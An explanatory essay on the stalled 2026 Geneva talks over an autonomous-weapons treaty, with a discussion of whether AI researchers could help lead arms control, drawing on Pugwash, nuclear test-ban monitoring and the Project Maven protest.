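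Treaty talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. More than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons at the convention's review conference in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

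Russia held up the conference on its first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The last session ran until almost five in the morning on Saturday, November 21, by which time the argument had narrowed to the verb "negotiate". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) explains that Russia would not accept the word, so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Negotiating would have meant working toward a treaty. An instrument can be anything from a binding protocol to a list of good practices, and its supporters will have to fight over its legal status at a later meeting.

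The United States also opposed binding rules, which is why JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both countries in its headline. Washington proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but the parties settled on two. In that time they are to decide which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which they should only regulate, the conference's chair said in Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, presents the result as an agreement. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the consensus far short of what was needed. Its criticism is hard to dismiss, since the convention has produced no new law regulating a weapon in 30 years.

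States that are tired of waiting could negotiate their own treaty outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel landmines did this after a disappointing conference in Geneva in 1996 and had a treaty by the end of 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could put pressure on arms makers and smaller armies, but it would leave out the countries that most fear each other's forces.

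### Whether scientists could help lead

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that diplomats cannot solve these problems without AI researchers. They want researchers to help lead arms control, and they point to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting privately in 1957.

The record suggests that scientists prepared the argument for limiting missile defenses and that leaders adopted it when it suited them. In the mid-1960s, American scientists used Pugwash meetings to explain to Soviet colleagues why such defenses could speed up an arms race. Kosygin still rejected the argument in 1967, and the two governments signed the ABM Treaty only in 1972, when both also had other reasons to do so.

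Scientists could also promise too much. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts agreed in Geneva that about 170 monitoring stations on land could police a ban on nuclear tests. Within months, new American data suggested that small underground explosions would be much harder to detect than the experts had thought. Soviet officials suspected a trick, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. AI researchers could do similar damage if they overstated their ability to detect hidden training runs or hidden aims in a model.

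Leading AI researchers are also less independent than the physicists at Pugwash, many of whom held university posts or advised governments. The AI researchers often own shares in the companies whose products an agreement would restrict. Their knowledge may be both a trade secret and out of date within a year, whereas the basic facts of nuclear fission did not change between Pugwash meetings. Chinese researchers may need permission to travel, but so did Soviet scientists, whose statements were useful partly because Moscow had allowed them.

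Unofficial exchanges have come before official ones. The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua experts began more than four years before the US and Chinese governments first met on AI in Geneva. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the leaders agreed in May 2026, four months before the public announcement, to launch a new official dialogue. Officials had the experts' vocabulary and contacts to draw on, though the sequence doesn't show that the experts caused the agreement.

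AI researchers' jobs give them one direct form of influence over military AI, the ability to refuse the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and the company let its contract lapse. The protest hardly affected the program, which the Pentagon continued with other suppliers. It changed Google's conduct for a few years, but in 2025 the company dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

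In their research agenda, Fujimoto and Benz suggest capping compute for military systems alone, on the hypothesis that it tracks danger more closely there than in AI generally, and they want experiments to test this. The hypothesis may hold for large models that plan campaigns, but it looks doubtful for drones, since the software that recognizes a tank can run on a cheap chip inside the weapon. Their proposal to measure how humans lose authority is more likely to produce quick results. Researchers could start with the officers who review a machine's recommendations, and record how long they take, how often they disagree, and whether they were right to.
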